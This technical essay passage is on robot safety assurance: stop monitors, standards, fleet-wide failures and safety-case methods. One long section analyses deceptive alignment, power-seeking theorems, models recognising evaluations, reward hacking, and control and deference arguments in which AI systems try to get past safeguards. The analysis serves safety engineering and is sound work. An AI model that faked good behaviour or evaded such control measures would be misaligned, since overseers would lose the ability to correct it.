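Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, recorded a G1 humanoid robot picking up and delivering an object. They replayed moments from the recordings in simulation, triggered a fixed stopping policy at each one, and noted whether the robot reached a stable stance without falling or hitting anything. They then trained a neural network to predict the outcome. Because most moments are safe, they took extra samples where the network's errors were largest. With about 7,300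 samples, this raised the share of unsafe moments the network detected in simulation from 78.3% to 87.9%. The unsafe moments came mainly while the robot was picking up or placing the object, when its upper body could hit something during the stop.

The network detected 94.1% of unsafe moments in recordings from the real robot that were not used in training, but it also classed 30% of safe moments as unsafe. In simulation, its accuracy on unsafe moments fell from 88.8% to 74.7% when the floor had more grip than usual, because the robot tripped in ways missing from the training data. This is an example of distributional shift, which a factory could cause by changing its floor coating.

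Sun and colleagues argue that the monitor can meet SIL 2 because its most cautious setting recognised more than 99% of unsafe moments in simulation. This argument does not hold, because a 99% success rate is at best comparable to SIL 2 for a protective function needed less than once a year. For a function in frequent use, SIL 2 requires fewer than one dangerous failure in a million hours. The cautious setting also rejected 38% of safe moments, and the result on the real robot was below 99%. Three of the Siemens researchers who built the cube-carrying cell co-authored this study, yet in their own paper they describe the monitor's output as a probability and not a certifiable guarantee.

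Long and colleagues combine their stop policy with two learned estimates, one of the probability that a stop will succeed and one of how close the robot is to falling. The robot tries to stop upright only if both estimates have been favourable for five control steps in a row (a tenth of a second). Otherwise its joints go into a damped mode and it falls.

In simulation, the stop policy succeeded from 96.4% of 179,650 starting positions taken from recordings of human movement. In a separate test on more familiar movements, the combined check wrongly approved 31 of the 797 stops that failed (3.9%). On the unfamiliar human movements, a combined check wrongly approved 18.5% of the failed stops.

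Long and colleagues also ran 150 trials on a real G1, triggering each stop near the hardest moment of a movement. Six of the 120 stops in the four easier movements failed, as did 28 of the 30 in the hardest. They had not recorded the robot's posture, so they inferred these failures from the monitor's own readings, which makes the trials weak evidence that the monitor is accurate. If 5% of stops failed, as in the easier movements, a factory robot that needed two stops an hour would fail to stop safely about once every ten hours. Stops at random moments would probably fail less often, but the rate would have to fall by a factor of 100,000 to reach the limit for PL d.

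These monitors can still make falls rarer, and engineers could use them to find which movements to slow down or forbid. They do not close the fail-passive gap, because each adds another learned component whose failure rate someone would have to establish.

### A standard for robots that balance

When ISO proposed a new standard for such robots, it explained that the existing ones leave them out. ISO 3691-4 for driverless trucks excludes them, ISO 10218 does not cover the risks of moving around, and ISO 13482 for service robots does not apply in industry. The new standard, ISO 25785-1, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, will cover industrial robots that could become unstable without power, whether they have legs or wheels. It excludes robots in homes and other non-industrial settings. A second part will cover complete applications, such as a humanoid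 at a conveyor. ISO 25785-1 has reached stage 30.20, which means the committee has begun consulting on a draft.

ZDNet Korea's *"휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화* (2026) reports that Carole Franklin of the Association for Advancing Automation, a US trade body, expects the ISO safety standard for humanoid robots to be published around May 2028. More than 120 experts from 17 countries are working on it. DIN, the German standards body, lists a parallel European project that began in January 2026. The EU's Machinery Regulation takes effect in January 2027, so for at least 15 months manufacturers of walking robots will have to justify their own definitions of a safe stop.

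## Do deception, power-seeking and dangerous capabilities matter in a narrow component?

Deception and power-seeking, as general-AI researchers use the terms, require abilities that a person detector and a walking policy lack. Both components would also pass any test for dangerous capabilities, but only because nothing they can output would fail one. Two related problems do affect them: a component can pass its tests for the wrong reason, and one fault can affect every robot that runs the same network.

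### What a deceptive system has to know

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2019) considers trained networks that search for actions that score well on some internal objective. Training selects a network for its behaviour, so this internal objective may differ from the one the developers intended. In deceptive alignment, the network behaves as the developers want during training so that training does not change its objective, then pursues that objective afterwards.

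In one example, a robot crosses a small grid five times. The developers want it to go to corner A, but its own objective is to reach corner B as often as possible. Training can correct it only during the first two runs. If it goes to B on the first run, training corrects it and it reaches B only once. If it goes to A on the first two runs, it can go to B on the remaining three.

Hubinger and colleagues give three conditions for this behaviour:

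1. The network's objective extends beyond the next update to its weights.
2. The network can model the fact that training is selecting it for some objective, and has some idea what that objective is.
3. The network expects the threat of modification to end.

Without the first condition, the network gains nothing by protecting its objective, so it heads for B at once, and the developers see the problem.

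A person detector meets none of these conditions. It processes one image at a time, and its output doesn't affect which image comes next, so training can't reward a plan that spans several images.

A walking policy comes closer to raising these concerns because its actions affect what happens later. But those effects end with the training episode, when the simulator returns the robot to a starting position. The policy's inputs, such as joint angles, the direction of gravity and the commanded speed, don't describe the training process.

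Hubinger and colleagues warn that even a fairly modest network could gradually learn about its training, if each piece of information raised its score. This seems unlikely in a walking policy, since knowing about future weight updates would not help a robot keep its balance. A grasping policy that keeps learning in the factory is slightly closer to the case they describe, because how it leaves the castings after one grasp affects the next. Training could therefore favour behaviour that raises the policy's score after an update, though the policy would still have no model of being trained.

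A deceptive system could use the move from a simulator to the real world, among other differences, as a sign that training is over. Walking policies often behave worse after this move because real motors and floors differ from simulated ones. This is ordinary distributional shift, and engineers can detect it by testing the policy on the real robot.

### Keeping options open on two legs

The main formal argument for power-seeking is a theorem in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) about the best policy under most possible reward functions. Suppose a robot can settle permanently in one of three positions or be switched off, and someone assigns four different rewards to these outcomes at random. Being switched off gets the highest reward only one time in four, so three-quarters of the assignments favour avoiding shutdown, even though nobody set out to reward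 survival.

The original theorem guarantees at least half. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) raises this to three-quarters for a similar toy environment. It adds that perhaps only one reward function in a million would make it best for Pac-Man to die immediately.

Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and measure it by averaging the best achievable reward over many reward functions. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a state with no alternatives has a power of 1/2. A state that offers a free choice between two permanent positions has a power of 2/3, and one that offers a choice among n has a power of n/(n + 1).

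For a walking robot, keeping options open mostly means not falling over, since a robot on the floor can do few of its tasks. Engineers can measure how close it is to losing that option with a quantity called the divergent component of motion:

ξ = x + v/ω, where ω = √(g/H)

Here x is the horizontal position of the robot's centre of mass, v is its horizontal speed, H is its height above the floor and g is gravitational acceleration. Caron (2026) explains in *Koopman DCM* that without control, ξ diverges and the robot falls.

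Kyriakopoulos, Kumbhar and colleagues (2026), in *Capturability-Aware Footstep Planning in Cluttered Environments*, use ξ to determine whether a humanoid can still stop within N steps. In the forward direction, ξ can be at most a distance d(N) ahead of the supporting foot at the start of a step:

d(N) = e^(−ωT) × (L + d(N − 1)), with d(0) = 0

T is the duration of a step and L is the longest step the robot can take. Suppose H is 0.8 m, T is 0.4 s and L is 0.5 m. If the centre of mass is directly above the foot, the robot can stop in one step from 0.43 m/s and in two steps from 0.54 m/s. Above about 0.57 m/s, the robot cannot stop in any number of steps in this simplified model.

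A good walking policy seeks power in Turner and colleagues' sense, because it avoids states that would end its ability to do anything else. But the states it was trained on describe only joints, speeds and contact with the floor, and don't include an off switch or people it could disempower.

A robot can still endanger people by keeping its balance. If someone bumps into it, it may have to take a half-metre step to stay upright, and a worker's foot may be in the way. Kyriakopoulos and colleagues describe a planner that chooses steps that keep the robot clear of obstacles and able to stop. In simulation, when a door that the planner had treated as open was closed, the robot slowed down and stepped in place. The planner uses conventional optimisation, and its guarantee covers only a simplified model of the robot.

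Some learned policies also recover from falls. The policy in *Unified Walking, Running, and Recovery for Humanoids via State-Dependent Adversarial Motion Priors* (2026) gets a real robot back on its feet from lying face down or face up. In a factory, a fallen robot that gets up could injure a worker kneeling to inspect it. Engineers should block this recovery after a protective stop until someone outside the cell resets the machine.

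### What the theorem adds for a robot

Philosophers disagree about how much the theorem establishes even for general AI. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that the result depends on how the modeller divides the world into states. If the modeller replaces the single "off" state with a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave, most reward functions will favour entering that network. Similarly, a simulator could represent a fall as one final state or as a thousand different postures on the floor. That choice could change which outcome most reward functions favour, even though the robot is the same.

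Thorstad also argues that finding power useful is different from pursuing it by any means. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank for it.

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) defends part of the original claim. It concludes that power is useful for a wide range of goals, but that we often cannot rank an agent's options by power without knowing something about its goals. The claim is more useful for predicting the behaviour of agents that could gain near-absolute power.

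A walking policy has no such opportunity, and its engineers wrote its reward function. They may not know exactly what the policy has learned, but they will find out more by testing it than from a theorem about randomly chosen rewards. Turner and colleagues caution that learned policies are rarely optimal, although *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) extends the theory to learned policies.

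### Capability thresholds and fixed outputs

Developers of the most capable general-purpose models set dangerous-capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. To find out whether a model has reached one, they might compare how well novices plan a biological experiment with and without its help. They might also test whether it can break into a simulated computer network or carry out AI research on its own. If the model reaches a threshold, the developer may restrict access to it or delay its release.

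A person detector outputs a list of boxes with a confidence score for each, and a walking policy outputs target positions for the robot's joints. Neither can output a recipe for a pathogen or a program that attacks a network. This is the simplest kind of inability argument, and it requires no testing because the output format rules out these capabilities. A manufacturer could truthfully say that its detector passed every evaluation for them, but this would be no evidence that the detector finds crouching workers.

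The same detector could be used in a weapon. Williams and Yampolskiy point out that an accident with a machine designed to kill is potentially much worse than one with a machine that does harm only when it malfunctions. But the network would produce the same outputs in the weapon as in the factory, so the analyst has to assess the machine that uses them.

Larger systems have some of the abilities that deception requires. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) found that leading models could often distinguish tests from ordinary use. Those models can interpret instructions and plan, unlike a detector or a walking policy.

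### Passing a test for the wrong reason

A component with no such abilities can still do well in tests and fail in use. This can happen through shortcut learning, where a network relies on something that happened to accompany the correct answer in its training data. The detector that finds orange vests instead of people is one example.

A detector that relies on a shortcut can pass tests even in the real workplace. Suppose a warning lamp within the camera's view lights up whenever someone enters the bin-picking cell. The detector could learn to report a person whenever the lamp is on. It would then detect every worker, including those crouching, but could miss them if the bulb failed.

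If a bulb lasts 20,000 hours and the factory takes ten hours to replace it, the detector would miss about 20 entering workers per bulb, or 10⁻³ dangerous failures per hour, which is a thousand times the limit for PL d. A four-month test in one cell would have about a 14% chance of including a bulb failure. Testing a thousand cells would probably reveal the problem within days, but covering the lamp for five minutes would reveal it sooner.

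Williams and Yampolskiy describe research by Ilyas and colleagues on image classifiers that rely on another kind of shortcut, patterns too subtle for people to notice. These patterns help to identify objects even in new datasets, so the classifier passes its tests without any deception. But a tiny change to the image can disrupt the patterns and change the classifier's answer. Developers can train a classifier to ignore such patterns, but this makes it somewhat less accurate.

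Shortcut learning and deceptive alignment can produce the same test results, but they call for different responses. A detector that relies on a lamp being on will fail whenever the lamp is off, whether or not it is being tested, so testing it with the lamp on and off exposes the fault. A deceptive system might recognise the new test and behave well in that too. Better experiments are enough for a narrow component, and the team does not have to hide the testing from it.

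### One update, every robot

A worn-out contactor disables the stop on one robot, but a faulty neural network update can cause a common-cause failure, in which every robot in a fleet misses the same kind of worker on the same day. Bloomfield and Rushby's examples of recent system failures include the 2024 CrowdStrike outage, in which one faulty update to security software crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers.

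Suppose a manufacturer has 1,000 robots, each in a cell that a worker enters twice an hour, and the worker crouches in 1% of those entries. If an update makes the detector miss one crouching worker in ten, the fleet will miss two workers an hour, or 48 in the first day.

The manufacturer can limit the damage by installing the update on ten robots first, with their light curtains still in control. Those ten would miss about three workers in a week, so a team reviewing the video would have about a 97% chance of seeing at least one miss. This catches only serious faults. An update that failed once in 100,000 hours would be ten times over the limit for PL d, but the chance of a failure during that week would be less than 2%.

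Attackers could exploit the same route. Many developers download models from shared sites such as Hugging Face, and some of those models control robots. Someone who altered a file there could affect every manufacturer that used it, so manufacturers should check that the weights they install match the ones they tested.

### How severity grows

The harm a component can cause depends on the machines it controls. A rough estimate of the number of people struck per hour is

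N × λ × ρ × πr²

where N is the number of robots, λ is how often each one moves out of control per hour, ρ is the number of people per square metre and r is the robot's reach. The table assumes one uncontrolled movement in a million hours, one person per 20 m² and no working guard. It also assumes that the robot hits everyone within reach, which overstates the number struck.

| | Small arm | Large arm |
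|---|---|---|
| Moving mass and speed | 5 kg at 0.5 m/s | 50 kg at 2 m/s |
| Energy of a collision | 0.6 J | 100 J |
| Reach | 0.5 m | 1.5 m |
| People struck per year, 1,000 robots | 0.3 | 3 |
| People within reach if all 1,000 fail at once | 39 | 350 |

Tripling the reach multiplies the number of people at risk by nine, and doubling the speed multiplies the energy by four. A larger fleet increases yearly injuries only in proportion to its size, but it also makes it possible for a single event to injure hundreds of people. The failure rate per robot doesn't show this possibility, because the rate is the same whether the failures are spread over years or happen together.

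If a robot's collisions are too weak to injure anyone, their energy matters more than the number of people struck. ISO 10218 already uses this idea in its class of weak robots, which is a kind of capability threshold that suits robots.

### Does general AI differ in kind?

Williams and Yampolskiy quote an earlier work's claim that safety failures of narrow AI are about as important as general cybersecurity failures, while for general AI the matter is "fundamentally different". Writing in 2021, they add that present-day AI can do harm only with the power people put directly under its control. This still holds for the detector and the walking policy, which makes it possible to calculate an upper limit on the harm these components could do, as in the last row of the table.

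Bloomfield and Rushby observe that much discussion of AI risk concerns threats to human existence. They argue that lesser but widespread hazards will arise as developers embed AI in other systems, and they consider it urgent to give the people responsible for those systems ways to assess and reduce these hazards.

The two positions are compatible, since one concerns how bad a failure could be and the other what to work on now. Bloomfield and Rushby also say that one of their strategies, resilience, meaning recovery after something has gone wrong, does not apply directly to systems whose failure would be irreversible or threaten human existence. A manufacturer can withdraw a faulty detector and go back to the previous version, though this does not help workers already hurt. Nobody knows whether people could do the same with a general AI that had escaped their control.

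Bloomfield and Rushby's priority is the right one for robot makers. The comparison with cybersecurity is less helpful, because it could suggest that a detector's failures are no worse than lost data. Even if the harm has a calculable limit, a bad update to a fleet of large arms could kill people in many factories before anyone withdrew it.

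## Can one form of safety case serve both?

One form of safety case can serve both a robot's learned component and a general-purpose model, because it only requires people to state what they claim, why they believe it and what evidence they have. The evidence differs a great deal. Engineers can trace a requirement on a narrow component back to a hazard in the robot, whereas developers of general-purpose models mostly argue from what a model failed to do in tests.

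A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) traces the practice to Britain's nuclear industry, which adopted it in 1965 in response to the Windscale fire of 1957. Offshore oil and the railways followed after accidents in the 1980s, and high-rise housing after the Grenfell Tower fire of 2017. The regulator sets a goal, and the company has to show how its system meets that goal. This suits learned components, because a notified body assessing a person detector has few fixed criteria to apply.

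### Claim, argument and evidence

In the bin-picking cell, the claim might be that the arm always stops before anyone who walks in can reach it. The argument is that the light curtain detects anyone who enters, the arm stops within 0.3 seconds, and nobody can get from the curtain to the arm in that time. The evidence is a test of the curtain with a 30 mm rod, ten measurements of the stopping time, and a measurement of the distance from the curtain to the arm.

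Engineers often diagram the argument in a safety case using Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which breaks a claim into smaller claims until each one rests on a test result or other data. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) criticises a safety argument for advanced AI that attaches evidence directly to the claim that a model poses no risk of novel cyberattacks, with no argument in between. The equivalent in the cell would be to attach the ten stopping times directly to the claim that the arm can't hit anyone. Even if all ten were correct, the arm could still hit a worker who climbed in through a gap in the fence.

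### From the machine to the learned component

Researchers at the University of York have published a method for each level of the argument. Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE) covers the whole machine. Developers have to show that the machine is safe enough both within its defined operating conditions and outside them, for example when the lights fail. They identify hazardous scenarios, set requirements to control them and pass these requirements down through the design until some of them reach the learned component. Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS) applies from that point.

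Take the casting cart again, with a learned detector that slows it for people 8 m ahead and a laser scanner as the backup. The scanner protects the person, but a hard stop can throw a casting off the cart. The team therefore requires the detector to slow the cart in at least 99% of encounters. AMLAS has six stages:

| Stage | Takes in | Produces | For the cart's detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | System safety requirements; descriptions of the machine, its surroundings and the component | Safety requirements for the component | Slow the cart in at least 99% of encounters |
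| 2. Safety requirements | The component's safety requirements | Requirements that machine-learning engineers can build to | Find a person 8 m away within 0.3 seconds, even in dust or when a pallet hides their legs |
| 3. Data management | The machine-learning requirements | Data requirements, a justification for them, and data for training, internal tests and verification | Images from the cart's own camera model on every shift, with crouching people and checked labels |
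| 4. Model learning | Requirements, training data and internal test data | The model, a development log and internal test results | A trained network and a record of why the team chose it |
| 5. Verification | Requirements, the model and verification data | Verification results and a log | Results from encounters that the developers have not seen |
| 6. Deployment | System safety requirements, the same descriptions, the model and operating scenarios | Integration test results and a log of erroneous behaviour | Trials with a loaded cart, with every hard stop recorded |

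Each stage also produces its own part of the written argument, and a failure at any stage can send the team back to an earlier one.

The verification in stage 5 is feasible because the scanner lowers the target. By the 3/n rule, 300 representative encounters without a miss support the 99% figure. The bin-picking detector would need six million entries without a miss if it replaced the light curtain. Habli and colleagues make the same point about aircraft, where a monitor on an AI component's output can reduce what has to be shown about the component.

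The mention of dust in stage 2 matters because average accuracy can hide a weakness in particular conditions. Habli and colleagues describe tests in which researchers gradually added haze to images, and which network performed best depended on how thick the haze was. A team that chose its network using clear images might therefore choose the wrong one for a dusty aisle.

Some evidence suggests that tracing requirements in this way changes what a model learns. In one example, researchers trained a system by trial and error to recommend drug doses for sepsis. Sudden dose changes can harm patients, and the system recommended them in 35% of cases, compared with 3% for clinicians. The researchers then penalized such changes and adjusted the model's inputs, which cut the rate to 8%, still more than twice that of clinicians.

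AMLAS assumes that the system safety requirements it starts from are correct, so a hazard the team missed under SACE will be missing from all six of its stages. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles based on Assurance 2.0* (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025) adds that the evidence takes a lot of work to produce, few tools exist to help, and AMLAS does not fully cover components that keep learning in use.

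### What changes for trial-and-error learning

AMLAS was written for components that learn from labelled data. A policy trained by reinforcement learning creates its own data by acting, so there is no dataset to inspect beforehand. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts the method for these policies as AMLAS-RL.

Stage 3 changes the most. It now produces plans instead of datasets, with one plan each for training, the developers' own tests and verification. An independent team writes the verification plan, and the developers do not see it while they are building the system. Under AMLAS, data must be relevant, complete, accurate and balanced, and Imrie and colleagues apply the same criteria to the simulator. For example, the simulator must reproduce the machine's real dynamics and cover the conditions in which the machine will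 work.

Requirements also change, because the safety of a single wheel command depends on what follows it. The team has to judge whole sequences of actions, so the requirements for the policy largely overlap with those for the machine. In stage 4, the developers record the reward function in the development log. To catch reward hacking, verification then has to use measurements other than the reward.

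Imrie and colleagues demonstrate the method on a simulated two-wheeled delivery vehicle. In at least 60% of missions, it must reach its destination before its energy runs out. It may spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones and may hit an obstacle in no more than 10% of missions. These targets would be far too lax for a factory, but they are enough to show how the stages work.

| | Developers' tests | Random verification tests | Tests starting near the obstacle |
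|---|---|---|---|
| Trials | 1,000 | 500 | 250 |
| Reached the destination | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% |
| Average time in unsafe zones | 15.9 steps | 15.5 steps | 23.5 steps |
| Hit the obstacle | 7.6% | 5.4% | 7.6% |

The vehicle passed the developers' tests and the random verification tests, but it missed two of its three targets when the verification team started it close to the obstacle. Imrie and colleagues advise going back to stage 3. The missed targets are a good reason to let a separate team choose difficult tests.

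The figures are weaker evidence than the pass marks suggest. With 1,000 trials, the 60.2% success rate has a margin of error of about three percentage points, so the true rate could easily be below 60%. If the measured rate stayed at 60.2%, the team would need more than 160,000 trials to show with 95% confidence that the target was met. The 57.6% result has a margin of about six points, so it doesn't clearly show a failure either. In addition, the 20-step limit applies to each mission, but the tests report an average. A vehicle that spent 32 steps in unsafe zones on half its missions and none on the rest would average 16, even though it broke the limit on half of them.

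### Four arguments for advanced AI

Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) applied the form to advanced AI in *Safety Cases*. The top-level claim in their version is that a system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, such as thousands of deaths, while deployed. They propose four kinds of argument to support this claim (inability, control, trustworthiness and deference) and expect developers to move from one to the next as AI becomes more powerful.

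An inability argument is the claim that the model could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting. A red team works out how someone might use the model to cause one, then designs simpler tasks that anyone following those strategies would have to be able to do. If the model fails the tasks even after being trained on them, the developers conclude that it can't carry out the strategies. The argument works only if the red team is about as good as real attackers at thinking of strategies. McDermid and colleagues question how strong such an argument can be when nobody fully understands the model.

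For a robot, an inability argument rests on limits on force and speed. If an arm's motors can't move it fast enough to injure anyone, no network output can change that. Engineers can show this without looking inside the network or guessing what strategies it might use. The argument is stronger than any available for a language model, but it covers only harm from the arm's own motion, and a sharp casting in the gripper could still cut someone.

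A control argument is that the model can't cause a catastrophe given the measures around it. On a robot, the equivalent of those measures is the guard. Clymer and colleagues assume that some of the models are trying to get past the measures. A guard on a cart also has to handle the worst command the controller could send, even though the controller has no intentions.

They also show how to put a number on control. Suppose a developer withdraws all its systems as soon as it catches one attempting serious harm. If the attempts are independent, the probability that one succeeds before any is caught is

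P(success) / (P(success) + P(caught))

If each attempt has a 2% chance of succeeding and a 50% chance of being caught, the chance that a system succeeds before it is caught is about 4%. Clymer and colleagues warn that attempts are not independent, because a system can learn from one that nobody noticed. The formula may work better for a frozen detector that its manufacturer withdraws after first noticing a miss, because the detector learns nothing from earlier misses.

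In a trustworthiness argument, developers accept that the system could cause a catastrophe but argue that it reliably behaves as intended. For a robot, developers using AMLAS collect this kind of evidence about the machine-learning component. Clymer and colleagues see two main obstacles, distributional shift and rare inputs that never came up in testing, and both apply to a person detector. One remedy they suggest is to show that a system would be dangerous only if it were faking good behaviour, and then that it is not faking. This does not work for a detector, which cannot fake anything and still misses crouching workers.

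In a deference argument, AI advisers judge that another system is safe, and developers rely on them as they would on human experts. This argument has almost no use for a narrow component such as a worker detector, because a person can watch a video and see whether the detector found the worker. A team might use a second network to search thousands of hours of video for possible misses, but they would have to check that network like any other measuring tool.

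### Can AI vouch for AI?

McDermid and colleagues call deference "AI is guarding AI" and object that both AIs could fail in the same way. Two models are likely to have similar limitations if they were trained on the same data or adapted from the same original. Deference is meant to support claims about the most powerful systems, but they think it may be the argument most prone to this weakness, particularly if a model has learned to game its evaluation. They also compare deference to the halting problem, the problem of deciding whether any given program will ever finish, which no program can solve in every case. That comparison seems too strong, since an adviser, like a human inspector, only has to be right about the system it is assessing.

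Clymer and colleagues partly anticipated the objection. In one version of their argument, several advisers have to agree that a system is safe. Developers then argue that the advisers are unlikely to all be wrong at once unless they are faking good behaviour, and make a separate argument to rule out faking.

This is not a sufficient answer, because advisers could share a blind spot without any faking. Two person detectors, for example, can both miss crouching workers because their training data included too few of them. Clymer and colleagues also accept that the argument fails if the advisers' real work differs too much from the tasks on which people tested them. This is a problem because developers most need advisers for work that people can't check. Clymer and colleagues propose using trusted, weaker systems to develop slightly stronger ones, so that no single step is large. Each step would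 still need evidence that the advisers didn't share the same errors.

### Arguing after the model exists

Anthropic and Google DeepMind refer to safety cases in their safety frameworks, and the UK's AI Security Institute has published sketches of possible safety cases. Habli and colleagues report that Google DeepMind, in version 2.0 of its framework, considers safety cases for the risk that a model helps someone carry out a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack.

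An earlier version called for a safety case to keep incidents below a set number. McDermid and colleagues point out that for harms this severe, any number above zero seems too high. They suggest counting each time a safeguard is triggered as an incident, so that several safeguards would have to fail before anyone was hurt. The cart's team does much the same when it records hard stops, because each one means the scanner caught something the detector missed.

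Feakins and colleagues argue that safety cases for advanced AI leave out much of the original safety-case method. In their view, developers typically build the model first and then argue that it is safe to release because tests found nothing dangerous. An aircraft engine, by contrast, is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its design, and tests such as bird strikes are one step among many. They want safety cases to begin before training and continue until the system is retired, so that developers can change how they train the model in response to concerns about a hazard.

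A safety case written at the end can't influence the design. But a record of careful design choices is weaker evidence of safety for a model than for an engine. Engineers know from physics how a thicker blade affects an engine's strength, while developers know much less about how a choice in training affects whether a model will deceive people. A person detector falls somewhere in between, since training it on images of crouching workers will probably help it detect them.

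The two fields also differ in how they set the level of risk that counts as "acceptably safe". The bin-picking cell takes its target from ISO 13849-1, but no comparable standard exists for the most advanced models. Clymer and colleagues mention a 0.1% chance of catastrophe during a deployment as an example threshold. Feakins and colleagues note that if the harm could be the end of humanity, multiplying its probability by its severity appears to give an infinite risk, however small the probability. They turn to the British principle that risk should be as low as reasonably practicable, under which a company can stop when further reductions would cost far more than they are worth. But if the possible loss is unlimited, no cost of reducing the risk is out of proportion to it, so the company could never stop.

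### One system argument, separate modules

Habli and colleagues propose a single structure for both kinds of system, which they call the Balanced, Integrated and Grounded (BIG) argument. It has four kinds of module:

- The ethics argument is at the top and weighs safety against other values, such as privacy. It also covers who benefits from the system and who bears the risk.
- The system safety argument covers the machine and its surroundings, using SACE.
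- The purpose-specific model argument covers a model trained for one job, using AMLAS.
- The general-purpose model argument covers a model's broad capabilities and its guardrails, using evaluations, audits and red teaming.

A system argument can rest on one or more model arguments of either kind. The cart needs one purpose-specific module for its detector and no general-purpose module. If a company had adapted the detector from a general-purpose vision model, an optional link would connect the detector's module to a module for that model.

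The ethics module is relevant in a factory too, because it covers questions that the other modules leave open, such as whether it is fair for workers at the first factory to bear more risk than workers at later ones. Habli and colleagues would require the case to justify how risks and benefits are shared, and would not allow any group to bear risk without benefit.

The structure is convincing because it keeps claims about a model separate from the claim that the machine is safe. Evidence that a vision model can't help someone build a weapon supports a claim in the general-purpose module, but not the argument that the cart slows for people. The optional link is the least developed part. It shows where evidence about the original model would enter, but someone still has to work out which findings matter to the cart.

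*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) separates claims in another way, into direct assertions of safety, claims that hold only under stated constraints, and claims based on capability. Most claims about a robot are of the second kind. For example, "the cart is safe" means little until the team specifies the aisle, the load and the top speed.

### A well-formed case can be wrong

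In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Its safety case had missed the fire hazard that destroyed the aircraft. The official review found that many of those involved had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown for decades. Habli and colleagues cite the review as a warning that a safety case can become a paper exercise. They also acknowledge critics who say that there is little solid evidence that safety cases work, and that industries adopt them because they seem sensible.

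A robot maker could easily repeat the Nimrod mistake. After a year without an accident, the team might write a safety case for its detector by collecting documents that support what everyone already believes. Every claim in the safety case diagram would have evidence under it, and the diagram would look the same as one drawn by a team that had searched for faults.

The AMLAS-RL example shows on a small scale how a well-structured safety argument can still contain errors. Imrie and colleagues translate the vehicle's requirements into formal properties for a model checker, but the printed properties swap the labels for reaching the destination and hitting the obstacle. As written, they require the vehicle to crash in at least 60% of missions and arrive in no more than 10%. The printed reward formula also subtracts a negative penalty, so a crash would earn 10 points. Both are probably slips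 in the write-up, because the reported results match the intended versions. But a reviewer who checked only that every requirement had a matching formula would have missed them.

Assurance 2.0, which Bloomfield and Rushby developed, aims to prevent such mistakes by including "defeaters" in the safety case. These are reasons why a claim might be false, and the team has to answer each one or openly accept it as a remaining risk. The case also includes side claims that justify the steps in the reasoning. For instance, the step from "the detector finds people in the test images" to "the detector finds people in the aisle" needs a side claim that the images represent the aisle. A defeater might be that a warning lamp was lit in every image with a person in it. The team could cover the lamp to check whether the detector relies on it.

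According to Chen and colleagues, the goal is "indefeasible confidence", meaning that no credible new information would overturn the judgement. This may be achievable for a light curtain but seems out of reach for a detector that could fail on a new uniform, though searching for defeaters is still useful. Chen and colleagues also note that Assurance 2.0 has no standard way to break a claim down without leaving something out, and that confirmation bias is still a problem in practice. For example, a team that believes its detector is safe may write only defeaters that it can answer.

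A stronger measure is to have someone else look for faults. Clymer and colleagues recommend that regulators review a "risk case", which argues that the system is dangerous, alongside the developer's safety case. McDermid and colleagues think this might have considerable merit for advanced AI. Feakins and colleagues object that authorities such as the UK Ministry of Defence considered risk cases and rejected them, and that the inventors of risk cases meant them to replace safety cases. Habli co-wrote both the McDermid and Feakins papers, so he seems to have found the question hard to settle. This history is a weak reason to reject risk cases for learned components, since the independent team in the AMLAS-RL example found the vehicle's weakness by doing something similar on a small scale.

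## What changes when a general-purpose model controls the robot?

When a general-purpose model controls a robot, engineers can no longer list everything the robot might do, and the robot can hurt someone by doing exactly what a person told it to do. This makes it worth using some methods from general-AI research that were useless for a person detector, such as training the model to refuse harmful requests. The robot still needs the same force limits, separation distances and hard-wired stops as a layer beneath the model.

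### Calling skills or producing motion

In one common design, a language model plans the task and calls skills that engineers have prepared, such as "go to the table" or "pick up the apple". SayCan is an early example. Azeem, Hundt and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions*, explain that it picks the skill with the highest value of

p(the robot can complete the skill | its current state) × p(description of the skill | instruction)

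The language model supplies the second factor, which estimates how well the skill fits the instruction. Neither factor measures whether anyone could get hurt.

Newer planners also process video. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind model that can call any function that developers provide as a tool. In one demonstration, it fetches a snack by calling the navigation and arm functions of Spot, a four-legged robot from Boston Dynamics.

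In the other design, a vision-language-action (VLA) model produces the motion itself. According to *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), developers usually start with a model trained on images and text, then train it to imitate recorded robot demonstrations. *CLIFT* (2026) describes such a model controlling a Unitree G1 humanoid. The model receives two camera images and the robot's posture, and outputs target angles for the arms and hands and a walking velocity, covering 1.6 seconds of motion at a time. A separate learned controller converts this output into joint commands and keeps the robot balanced.

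The VLA model replans only after those 1.6 seconds, during which a person walking at 1.6 m/s covers almost 2.6 m. A faster system therefore has to stop the robot for people.

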